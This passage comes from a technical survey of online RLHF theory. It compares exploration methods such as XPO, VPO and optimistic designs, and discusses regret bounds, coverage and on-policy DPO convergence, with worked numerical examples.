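Win rates alone overstate the method's benefit, however, because they don't distinguish ties from losses. Plain SAIL with Phi-3 tied 60% of its comparisons and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. The judge also gave plain SAIL a slightly better average score. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer, as the theory assumes, Llama-3 improved more clearly. At $\gamma=0.1$, its wins rose from 5% to 13% and its losses fell from 69% to 59%. For Phi-3 in the same setting, wins rose from 16% to 23% and losses rose from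 40% to 43%.

An extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy may well stabilise training, and these results are some evidence that it does. They don't show that the bilevel formulation is responsible, since the same penalty could be added to iterative DPO, and Wu and colleagues' language-model experiments compare their method only with offline DPO and SAIL.

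## Guarantees for methods that explore deliberately

Bilevel methods handle the shifting data distribution by changing the training loss, whereas methods from learning theory keep the ordinary loss and change which responses people compare. The latter also assume that people's choices always follow the same true reward $r^*$, so the best policy, $\pi^*=\pi_{r^*}$, is the same however the data were collected. The problem is to find that policy with few comparisons.

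Theorists usually measure success by cumulative regret, the total shortfall of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ that the learner uses:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average shortfall per round does not shrink. If it grows like $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If it grows like $\log T$, halving the average shortfall takes about twice as many rounds.

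### Confidence sets for data the learner chose

Most of this theory starts from a reward that is linear in $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. A comparison provides information about $\theta^*$ only along the difference $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. The learner keeps track of the directions it has tested in the matrix $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With high probability, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

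$$\big|z\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big|\le \rho\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}\qquad\text{for every pair and every round.}$$

The square root measures how unfamiliar a pair is. With $\lambda=1$ and a difference of length 1, it is 1 for an untested direction and about 0.1 after 100 comparisons along that direction. The factor $\rho$ grows roughly like $\sqrt d$.

This guarantee holds even though earlier labels influence which pairs the loop compares next, because the proof assumes only that each new label is unbiased given the past. If the loop stops comparing a response after one loss, the estimate may be too low, but the wide interval shows how uncertain it is.

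An exploring learner adds the width of the interval to the estimated reward as a bonus, an approach called optimism. The learner then either earns a high reward or gets a comparison that corrects its estimate. A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use implies that with ten features and $\lambda=1$, the unfamiliarity of the chosen pair can exceed 0.5 at most 228 times, however many comparisons the learner collects. For rewards that aren't linear, $d$ is replaced by the eluder dimension, which measures how often reward models in a given class can fit the earlier data and still mispredict new data.

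In RLHF the bonus is added to the reward inside an exponent, so even a small bonus can greatly raise a response's odds. This is manageable with linear features, because a few comparisons are enough to estimate the reward of every response along the same feature direction. But a language model can write a vast number of unfamiliar responses, most of them nonsense, and there is no guarantee that training a neural reward model to give one of them a low score will also lower its scores for the others.

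### A main policy and an exploring one

Xiong and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind for the KL-penalised objective. In each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm collects $m$ comparisons between responses from two different policies:

1. The main policy is the exact optimum $\pi_{\hat r}$ for the reward fitted to all comparisons so far. It contains no bonus.
2. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, is the one whose average features differ from the main policy's in the least-tested direction.
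3. The second policy may move away from the main one only as far as the information is worth. Its KL divergence from the main policy, times $\beta$, must not exceed the uncertainty about the difference between them.

Suppose the responses in past pairs differed in length but never in whether they contained an example. The second policy would then differ from the main policy in its use of examples. The limit in step 3 keeps the second policy from writing nonsense just to be different. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the set of permitted second policies always contains $\pi^*$.

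Their theorem uses about $d\log d$ rounds, each with a batch of $m=d/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, for a total of order $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$. One of the main policies is then within about $\epsilon$ of the best, and the developer identifies it using a validation set. The constant $\gamma=1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function for reward gaps up to $B$, the bound on the length of $\theta$.

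For ten features, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each, ignoring constants. The batch size is close to what developers use, but the number of rounds is not. Both grow with the number of features $d$. With 100 features, the formula gives about 650 rounds of 260,000 comparisons each.

The theorem does not require old data with good coverage. If the developer has such data, the second policy can be $\pi_0$. Xiong and colleagues think this case is realistic, since Meta's Llama 2 project combined 1.5 million open-source comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

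The guarantee covers only the main policy, so bad responses from the second policy don't count against the method. This is reasonable when paid annotators read those responses, but less so when users do.

This guarantee predates SAIL and covers data that shifts with the learner's own updates, so the SAIL-RevKL paper's complaint about uncontrolled shift is unfair to the theory, though it does apply to the code that Xiong and colleagues ran. A neural network's uncertainty has no closed form, so in their largest experiment they replaced the second policy with the best of eight samples, ranked by a reward model, and ran three rounds. This method picks the highest-scoring response rather than the most informative one, which the theorem requires.

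### Putting the bonus into the loss

Two methods from 2024 avoid computing uncertainty. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), choose the reward that explains the comparisons well and also promises a high value to a policy that optimises it:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big\{L(r)-\alpha\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\Big\},$$

where $J_r$ is the KL-penalised objective under reward $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, this picks the most hopeful one.

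Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of the reward, so the promised value could grow without limit. Mei and colleagues therefore require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy. If that policy is $\pi_0$, the promised value equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_r)$, and the method becomes DPO with one extra term:

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

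The extra term lowers the probability of responses that $\pi_0$ would write, which leaves more probability for other responses. It is the SAIL-RevKL penalty with its sign reversed, although both are meant to keep later comparisons informative. Mei and colleagues also reverse the term's sign when they train on a fixed dataset, because a learner that can't test its estimates against new data should be pessimistic.

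For linear rewards, VPO has a proven regret bound of order $e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{dT}$, where $C$ bounds the length of the reward parameters. With $C=1$, the exponential factor is about 20 at $\beta=1$ and 163,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The simulations, with 10 and 50 possible responses, used $\beta=1$ and $\beta=5$, where the factor is small. In them, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the bonus for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. VPO also improved results in reported experiments with language models on a summarisation task.

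Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), arrived at nearly the same loss independently, and their bound has no $e^{1/\beta}$ factor. A major difference lies in the sampling. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, whereas XPO draws one from the current policy and one from $\pi_0$. Their proof shows why this helps. Write $f=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for a policy's implicit reward. Since $r^*-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ has the same value for every response to a prompt, namely the best achievable objective,

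$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi^*\big]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f-r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f-r^*]\Big).$$

The bonus reduces the first term. The bracketed expression is the policy's error in estimating the reward gap between its own responses and those of $\pi_0$. Comparing one response from each measures that gap. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if $\pi_0$ has good coverage.

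XPO's error after $T$ comparisons is of order

$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\Pi\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

where $R$ is the reward range and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. The coefficient $C_\Pi$, called coverability, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all those policies at once. It is at most 2 for a prompt with two responses, even if $\pi_0$ almost never writes one of them. But if the class contains a million policies that each favour a different response, $C_\Pi$ is about a million. The bonus removes the dependence on $\pi_0$, but the learner still has to search the space of responses.

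The number of comparisons scales with the square of $e^{2R}$. This square, $e^{4R}$, is about 55 for $R=1$ and 485 million for $R=5$. The $\gamma$ of Xiong and colleagues contains a similar factor. Xie and colleagues describe this dependence as intrinsic to Bradley-Terry because every earlier guarantee had it, but that does not prove it is unavoidable.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the choice of opponent. Suppose two responses are 5 and 6 points better than a typical response from $\pi_0$. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes about 2,000 comparisons for each response. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to identify it. A sampler that compares good responses with each other can therefore learn much faster than one that always compares against $\pi_0$.

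To test XPO, Xie and colleagues added the bonus to Dong and colleagues' three-round recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a preference model as the labeller. After the third round, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 without the bonus, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, against 24.9. It scored slightly lower on both after the first round. They caution that changing the random seed can move win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these gaps could be noise. They also sampled large batches of pairs from the current policy, rather than one response from each policy as in the theorem.

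### Starting from a poor model

Without a bonus, a loop can need a very large number of pairs to find a good response that $\pi_0$ rarely writes. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and A is better than B by 1 point. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by 22,000, so if $\pi_0$ writes A once in 2,000 times, the best policy writes it 92% of the time. A loop that samples both responses from its own policy needs about 1,000 pairs on average before A first appears. Until then, it only compares B with itself and learns nothing. At $\beta=0.05$, A can be as rare as one in 50 million under $\pi_0$ and still make up 91% of the best policy's responses, but the loop then needs about 25 million pairs on average to find it. XPO's bonus makes the policy write B less often because $\pi_0$ writes B so often, so A appears early.

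Xie and colleagues prove this formally for online DPO. For any $\beta$ below 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy it produces during the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons falls short by at least 1/8. The proof also works for iterative DPO with large batches and for offline DPO. On-policy sampling doesn't help, because the current policy fails to produce A.

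The exponential growth is less severe at common settings than it sounds. At $\beta=0.05$, the theorem guarantees failure for only six comparisons, while at $\beta=0.01$ it guarantees failure for 134,000. The ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ determines how rare a valuable response can be, so the risk is greatest for loops with large rewards and weak penalties. The theorem also covers only a single prompt, and a real model may learn to write A from comparisons on other prompts.

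The result applies to learners without a bonus, and it counts labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a different lower bound that covers exploring learners too but counts computation. They consider algorithms that can use the model only by sampling from it. A single hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can draw from $\pi_0$ until that response turns up, or search through the parameters for a policy that writes it, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. Unless it gets labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses, it must draw a number of samples of order

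$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\big\},$$

where $C^*$ bounds how much more often the best policy writes any response than $\pi_0$ does. In the example with A at one in 2,000, this ratio is about 1,800.

A poor $\pi_0$ therefore doesn't necessarily increase the amount of human feedback needed, but it does make the right responses to label harder to find. At $\beta=0.1$ and a reward range of 1, the middle term is only about 150. As with online DPO, the bound becomes severe when $\beta$ is small.

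Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and about as much sampling as the lower bound. It first draws many pairs from $\pi_0$ but asks for feedback only on pairs that differ in a direction it has not tested enough. It then fits a reward, ignores the fitted reward wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty, and samples from the resulting policy by drawing from $\pi_0$ and rejecting most of the draws. More computation in the first phase improves coverage without using more labels.

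The drawback is that the finished system also uses rejection sampling, so each response takes about $C^*$ draws from $\pi_0$, or some 1,800 in the example. This is hard to avoid, because Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that samples only from ordinary trained policies, as XPO does, can be efficient in both labels and running time on every problem in their class. XPO's guarantee assumes exact minimisation of its loss at every step, but the loss is not convex, and nobody knows how to minimise it in polynomial time even for linear rewards.

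### Faster learning from the KL penalty

Early bounds treated the KL penalty as a nuisance and obtained the same $\sqrt T$ regret as for learning without one. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that the penalty makes learning faster. If the learner deploys the exact optimum for a fitted reward with error $e$, then for small errors

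$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat r})=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\|\pi^*)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

The equality is the identity behind the closed-form policy. The shortfall scales with the square of the error. After $t$ comparisons the error is of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the shortfall is of order $1/t$, and its sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy from one response to another, and the shortfall can be as large as the error.

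Zhao and colleagues' KL-UCB algorithm adds an explicit bonus to the fitted reward and uses the policy that is exactly optimal for the sum. For linear rewards, it needs about $d^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ observations to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, instead of $d^2/\epsilon^2$. This is fewer only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$; at $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it is a tenth as many. The theorem assumes that the learner observes a noisy score for each response. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend to comparisons but do not prove it.

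Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove the bonus in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (this is a different Wu from the one behind SAIL-RevKL). They analyse a learner that fits a reward to the comparisons, deploys the exact optimum, and compares one of its responses with one from $\pi_0$. For Bradley-Terry preferences, this is XPO with the bonus set to zero. They prove that this learner's regret also grows like $\log T$.

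This doesn't contradict the lower bound for online DPO, because the regret has a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no optimal policy can write a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as $\pi_0$ does. Samples from $\pi_0$ therefore eventually cover the responses that matter, and the factor reflects how many samples this can take. It is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, but only 2.7 in the paper's simulations, which use six possible responses and $\beta=1$. In those simulations, the greedy learner did almost as well as the optimistic ones, with slightly higher regret in the long run.

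Theory doesn't yet settle whether an online RLHF loop needs an exploration bonus at ordinary values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, the lower bound rules out success within six comparisons, while the upper bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of 485 million. The two bounds apply to slightly different samplers, but the number of comparisons either sampler needs could lie almost anywhere between them.

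The table gives the approximate number of labels for an error of $\epsilon$, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of $R$, which is each paper's bound on the size of the reward or its parameters. A dash means the work is purely theoretical.

| Method | Labels needed | What its developers ran |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | $e^{2R}d^2/\epsilon^2$ | Language models, with best-of-eight sampling as the second policy |
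| VPO | $e^{4R+2R/\beta}d/\epsilon^2$ | Small simulations and language models |
| XPO | $e^{4R}C_\Pi\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | An 8B language model for three rounds |
| KL-UCB | $d^2/(\beta\epsilon)$, from direct scores | – |
| Greedy sampling | $e^{1/\beta}d^2/\epsilon$ | A simulation with six responses |
| SpannerSampling | $d^2/(\beta\min\{\epsilon,\beta\})$, from direct scores | – |

All six guarantees assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution, that raters never change their standards, and that the learner solves its optimisation problem exactly. They also assume that the model class contains either the true reward or the optimal policy.

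That last assumption excludes the case in which the drift does the most damage. The reward model that only measures length would violate it. As comparisons accumulated, its confidence set would shrink around the slope that best fit the pooled data, even though the resulting reward was wrong. An exploration bonus can't fix this, because it shrinks as data accumulate even if the model fits them poorly.

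### When no reward fits

Preference games relax one part of that assumption, because they allow intransitive choices. Ye and colleagues study a game between two policies, in which $P(y_1\succ y_2)$ is the probability that people prefer the first policy's response:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1\succ y_2)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0).$$

The first policy is chosen to maximize this value and the second to minimize it. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. Both players use the same policy at this equilibrium, and by symmetry the game's value is ½. The goal is to learn this policy. A learned policy's shortfall is ½ minus its value against the opponent that does best against it.

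The equilibrium policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\exp(w(y)/\beta)$, where $w(y)$ is the response's average win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. Unlike a fitted Bradley-Terry reward, this policy doesn't depend on which policy generated the compared responses, so estimates from any sufficiently varied source converge to it as comparisons accumulate.

In the earlier case, people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but are split evenly between A and C. The fitted reward led to a policy that almost always wrote B, and a policy that always wrote A would beat it in about 60% of comparisons. With the same $\pi_0$, the equilibrium policy at $\beta=0.1$ writes A 53%, B 35% and C 12% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$ the shares are 82%, 4% and 14%. C keeps a share because people choose it as often as A when comparing the two, and B doesn't dominate because it loses to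 A.

The same $\beta$ restrains the policy more here than in ordinary RLHF, since win rates differ by at most 1 while rewards can differ by much more. The equilibrium reflects only how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. If 60% of raters slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer another, the equilibrium favours the first.

Ye and colleagues' learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons and, like Xiong and colleagues' learner, uses a second policy that seeks out uncertainty. Wu and colleagues reduce the order to $1/\epsilon$ with greedy sampling, again with a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Their learner computes the exact equilibrium for the fitted preference model after every comparison. They found the uncertainty-seeking policy too hard to implement even for six responses, so they replaced it in their simulations with a tournament that keeps the best of several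 samples.

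## How coverage changes when the model samples only from itself

Most online loops run DPO on comparisons between the current model's own responses, without an exploration bonus or a second policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this loop can still learn quickly. As the policy gets closer to the target, its own responses can become better data for finding it. They track how coverage changes from round to round, whereas most earlier theory treats it as a fixed property of $\pi_0$.

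### Measuring coverage through features

Their policies all have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where the features $\phi$ have length at most 1 and the parameters $\theta$ have length at most $R$. The loop starts at $\theta=0$. The target $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward under the KL penalty, and they assume that some $\theta^*$ produces it. Comparing this form with the exact solution $\pi_0\exp(r^*/\beta)$ gives $r^*=\beta\,\theta^*\cdot\phi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses therefore requires $R\ge\Delta/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the distance that training may have to cover.

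The feature covariance

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,\phi(x,y)\big]$$

measures how much a policy's responses vary in each direction, and so how informative its pairs are. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)$. This means that the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as those of $\pi$ in any direction. Kim and colleagues write $C(r)$ for the worst coefficient among all policies whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

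If a prompt has two responses, A and B, that differ in one feature, the covariance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. In the earlier example, $\pi_0$ produces A once in 2,000 samples and the target produces it 92% of the time. As a result, 15% of the target's pairs contain both A and B, compared with only 0.1% of $\pi_0$'s pairs, so the coverage coefficient of $\pi_0$ is about 150.

### From one radius to the next

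Suppose the current policy $\pi_k$ is within distance $r_k$ of the target. The argument for the next round has four steps:

1. DPO fits $n$ pairs from $\pi_k$, so its predicted preference probabilities have a mean squared error of order $d/n$ on such pairs, where $d$ is the number of features.
2. With bounded rewards, the logistic function has a minimum slope, so a small error in probability implies a small error in the reward gap.
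3. The mean squared error in the reward gap equals $2\beta^2(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top V(\pi_k)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$.
4. $V(\pi_k)$ is at least $V(\pi^*)/C(r_k)$, and $V(\pi^*)$ is at least some $\lambda>0$ in every direction. The new parameters must therefore be close to $\theta^*$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new distance is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C(r_k),\qquad \xi=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2 n}\log\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta}.$$

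The bound holds only if the resulting $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$. A smaller radius improves coverage, which reduces the radius in the next round.

The main theorem applies this step $K$ times, which adds a factor of $K$ inside the logarithm. Choose a shrinking factor $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If the batch is large enough that $\xi\,C(R)$ is below roughly $\eta^2R^2$, then with high probability

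$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|\le\max\Big\{\frac{e\sqrt{\xi}}{\eta},\;R\,\eta^K\Big\}.$$

The KL divergence between the learned policy and the target is at most the square of this distance. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but only a larger batch can reduce the first term.

The table shows the recursion for $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, with the worst-case coverage $C(r)=e^{2r}$. These values of $R$ and $\beta$ allow reward gaps of up to 1. The threshold is the batch size at which the first round's bound equals the starting distance of 5.

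| Bound on the distance after | Batch 10% below threshold | Batch 10% above threshold | Batch twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5.27 | 4.77 | 3.54 |
| Round 2 | 6.91 | 3.78 | 0.82 |
| Round 3 | 35 | 1.40 | 0.054 |
| Round 4 | – | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| Round 5 | – | 0.037 | 0.024 |

Below the threshold, the guarantee already fails in round 1, and the later numbers only show how rapidly the formula grows. The failed guarantee doesn't prove that training would fail. Above the threshold, progress is slow at first and then very fast. At twice the threshold, a single batch from $\pi_0$ gives a bound of 3.54. Reducing it to 0.024 with data from $\pi_0$ alone would take about 21,000 times as many labels under the same formula.

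The theorem is useful for showing how the radii shrink, but its threshold is far too large to guide practice. With ten features, five rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and the largest possible $\lambda$ of 0.1, the threshold is about 100 billion comparisons per round. Even with perfect coverage throughout, it would be about 3 million.

### How many labels the loop saves

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from $\pi_0$. In their hardest case, $\pi_0$ almost always generates one response, while the target is nearly uniform. With $R=10$ and ten other responses, $\pi_0$ generates each of the ten about once in 8,000 samples. At $\beta=0.1$, each of the ten is about 0.9 points better than the common response, and the learner has to find the small differences among them. Each appears in only 1 in 4,000 of $\pi_0$'s pairs, compared with about one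 in six of the target's.

In such cases, an offline learner needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\epsilon$ of $\theta^*$, where $C=C(R)$. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, ignoring further logarithms and the dependence on $d$ and $\lambda$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $R=5$, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons offline and 3,900 on-policy for $\epsilon=0.1$, and 10 million offline and 250,000 on-policy for $\epsilon=0.01$.

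Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but that describes only the factor multiplying $C$, which is $1/\epsilon^2$ offline and $\log(R/\epsilon)$ on-policy. At high accuracy both totals grow like $1/\epsilon^2$, and the ratio of the offline total to the on-policy total approaches $C/R^2$, or 40 in this example. The printed comparison understates the offline requirement because the proof of the lower bound sets $\beta=1$, while the on-policy figure assumes $\beta\approx1/R$. A smaller $\beta$ means smaller reward gaps for the same $\theta$, so each label is less informative. Repeating the proof with $\beta=1/R$ multiplies the offline requirement by $R^2$ and raises the ratio to about $C$.

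Both approaches initially need about $C$ comparisons, because the first on-policy batch also comes from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ almost never generates the good response, the loop has almost no examples of it to learn from, as in Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO.

Equal batches use more labels than necessary. Shrinking the radius by a fixed factor takes a batch proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. With $C(r)=e^{2r}$, this quantity is 881 at $r=5$, 7 at $r=1$ and 122 at $r=0.1$. The loop therefore requires many labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the estimate must be precise. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, batches that shrink after the first round, followed by a large final batch, reach the target accuracy in about $\log R$ rounds. The total number of labels is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined. Published recipes, such as that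 of Dong and colleagues, use equal batches.

### Two rounds with a fixed sampler

A loop can also avoid the dependence on $C$ and $\lambda$ by sampling partly from a well-designed fixed distribution. Kim and colleagues build one using G-optimal design, a classical idea in experimental statistics that chooses measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty about any prediction. They first find the best mix of responses for each prompt and then the best mix of prompts. In each round, half of the sampling distribution comes from this design and half from the current policy.

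If a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, the design samples each half of the time. The mixture then samples A between 25% and 75% of the time, so at least 37.5% of pairs compare A with B, however rare A is under $\pi_0$.

Two rounds are enough in theory. The design's varied comparisons make the estimate after round 1 reasonably accurate for every response. The policy built from this estimate therefore covers the target well, and its own responses provide the precise comparisons for round 2. Each round takes about $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons if $\beta\approx1/R$ and $\epsilon$ is below about $1/d$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error on responses sampled from the target, not the distance between parameters. For $d=10$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 25,000 comparisons per round, ignoring constant factors. Xiong and colleagues' exploring method needs about $d\log d$ rounds and must recompute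 its second policy in each.

The design is hard to compute because it requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{235}$ responses of 50 tokens. A developer could approximate the design by choosing varied responses from a pool of samples, but the theorem wouldn't apply to that approximation, and a response missing from the pool would still get no labels. Kim and colleagues' experiments test other methods.

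### When the reference policy moves

The analysis of on-policy DPO keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference in every round. If the previous policy were the reference instead, each round would add the full reward gap between two responses, divided by $\beta$, to their log-odds, and $K$ rounds would give the compounded tilt described earlier, $\pi_K\propto\pi_0\exp(Kr^*/\beta)$. For example, if people prefer A to B 62% of the time, the final policy's implied preference for A, measured against $\pi_0$ with the original $\beta$, would be 92% after five rounds and 99% after ten.

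Kim and colleagues make this objection to REBEL, a method that fits log-probability ratios to score differences from a frozen reward model and uses the previous policy as its reference. They propose two repairs. One is to return to $\pi_0$ as the reference. The other keeps the moving reference but subtracts the reward that the policy has already absorbed:

$$\hat r_k=r-\beta_c\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}.$$

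With $\beta_c=\beta$, the accumulated tilt cancels and every round aims at $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$.

They treat $\beta_c$ as a tunable setting, and its value affects which policy the loop converges to. If exact updates have reached $\pi_0\exp(a_kr/\beta)$, the next round gives $a_{k+1}=1+(1-\beta_c/\beta)a_k$. For $\beta_c$ between 0 and $\beta$, $a_k$ converges to $\beta/\beta_c$, so the policy converges to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta_c)$. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta_c=0.0003$, both used in their experiments, the final tilt is 33 times that of a single update. After five rounds it is 4.7 times as large, compared with 5 times without the correction. At this setting, the correction keeps the tilt bounded but has little effect over a short run.

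Score differences from a reward model contain no label noise, so the error of on-policy distillation can fall as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. However, more rounds cannot reduce the error below the reward model's own error.

Whether the compounding tilt is a fault depends on the goal. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seek the policy with the highest reward, and they recommend resetting the reference because the tilt compounds. They measure coverage by how often a policy writes an optimal response. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, can make optimal responses exponentially rare while average reward rises, because probability first moves to responses that are good but not the best. A penalty towards $\pi_0$ doesn't prevent this, since it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward.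 Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, and with exact updates the gap to the maximum reward after $K$ rounds is at most $\beta\log(C_0)/K$, where $C_0$ is the average number of samples that $\pi_0$ needs to produce an optimal response.

Their reward is correct and never changes, which reasonably models a program that checks answers. When the reward is learned from people, a persistent error in it compounds along with the reward. Kim and colleagues' target also preserves variety among responses that people like about equally, which a policy that only maximizes reward may not do.

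### How much depends on the assumptions

**Varied target responses.** The target's responses must vary in every feature direction, but they hardly vary when the penalty is weak. In the earlier two-response example with a uniform $\pi_0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target writes A 99.995% of the time, so $\pi_0$'s pairs are about 5,500 times as informative as the target's own. Moving towards the target therefore makes the data less informative in this example. The theorem accounts for this by requiring a batch size that grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 0.000045 in this case. The theorem's improvement in coverage is for the worst policy within each radius, so a particular starting policy may already have better coverage than the target.

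The analysed algorithm fits only the newest batch of comparisons and discards all earlier ones. In the same example, a round near the target has about two useful pairs out of 20,000, and those pairs alone would determine the final reward gap. Fitting only new data simplifies the proof because the pairs in a batch are independent given the current policy. Many developers keep old comparisons, so their loops are less fragile than the one the theorem describes.

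The factor $e^{4\beta R}$ is about 7 for reward gaps of up to 1 but 22,000 for gaps of up to 5. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption $\beta\approx1/R$ partly by noting that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. But for a given range of rewards, lowering $\beta$ increases $R$ and leaves $\beta R$ unchanged. With gaps of up to 1, the worst-case coverage $e^{2R}$ rises from 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ to 485 million at $\beta=0.05$. Coverage may be much better in a particular problem, but Kim and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with $R$.

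Their results assume a class that contains the target, and they write that the results extend to other cases with an additional error term. In the recursion, however, poor coverage also multiplies an error that does not shrink with $n$, so the error acts like a batch that is always too small. This can lead to growing swings like those of the reward model that measured only length.

If the labels don't follow Bradley-Terry, the target may change with the sampler. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this mainly for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. IPO's solution multiplies $\pi_0$ by $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is a response's average win rate against the sampler's responses. They construct preferences that have a clear best-to-worst order, but for which the choice of sampler can put the best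 response in any position except last.

When the policy is also the sampler, these win rates change every round. For example, suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, and $\pi_0$ is uniform. The IPO update leaves a uniform policy unchanged, but to first order each round multiplies the size of a small deviation from it by about $0.096/\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$ deviations roughly halve every round, while at $\beta=0.05$ they nearly double and the policy cycles among the three responses. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can oscillate or collapse onto a few responses, identify settings that keep them stable, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

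### What fresh responses add without new labels

Fresh responses also have a benefit that doesn't require new preferences. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO on a fixed dataset with RLHF that trains a reward model once on the same dataset and then uses it to score the current policy's responses. They study the inner loop and leave repeated labelling to future work.

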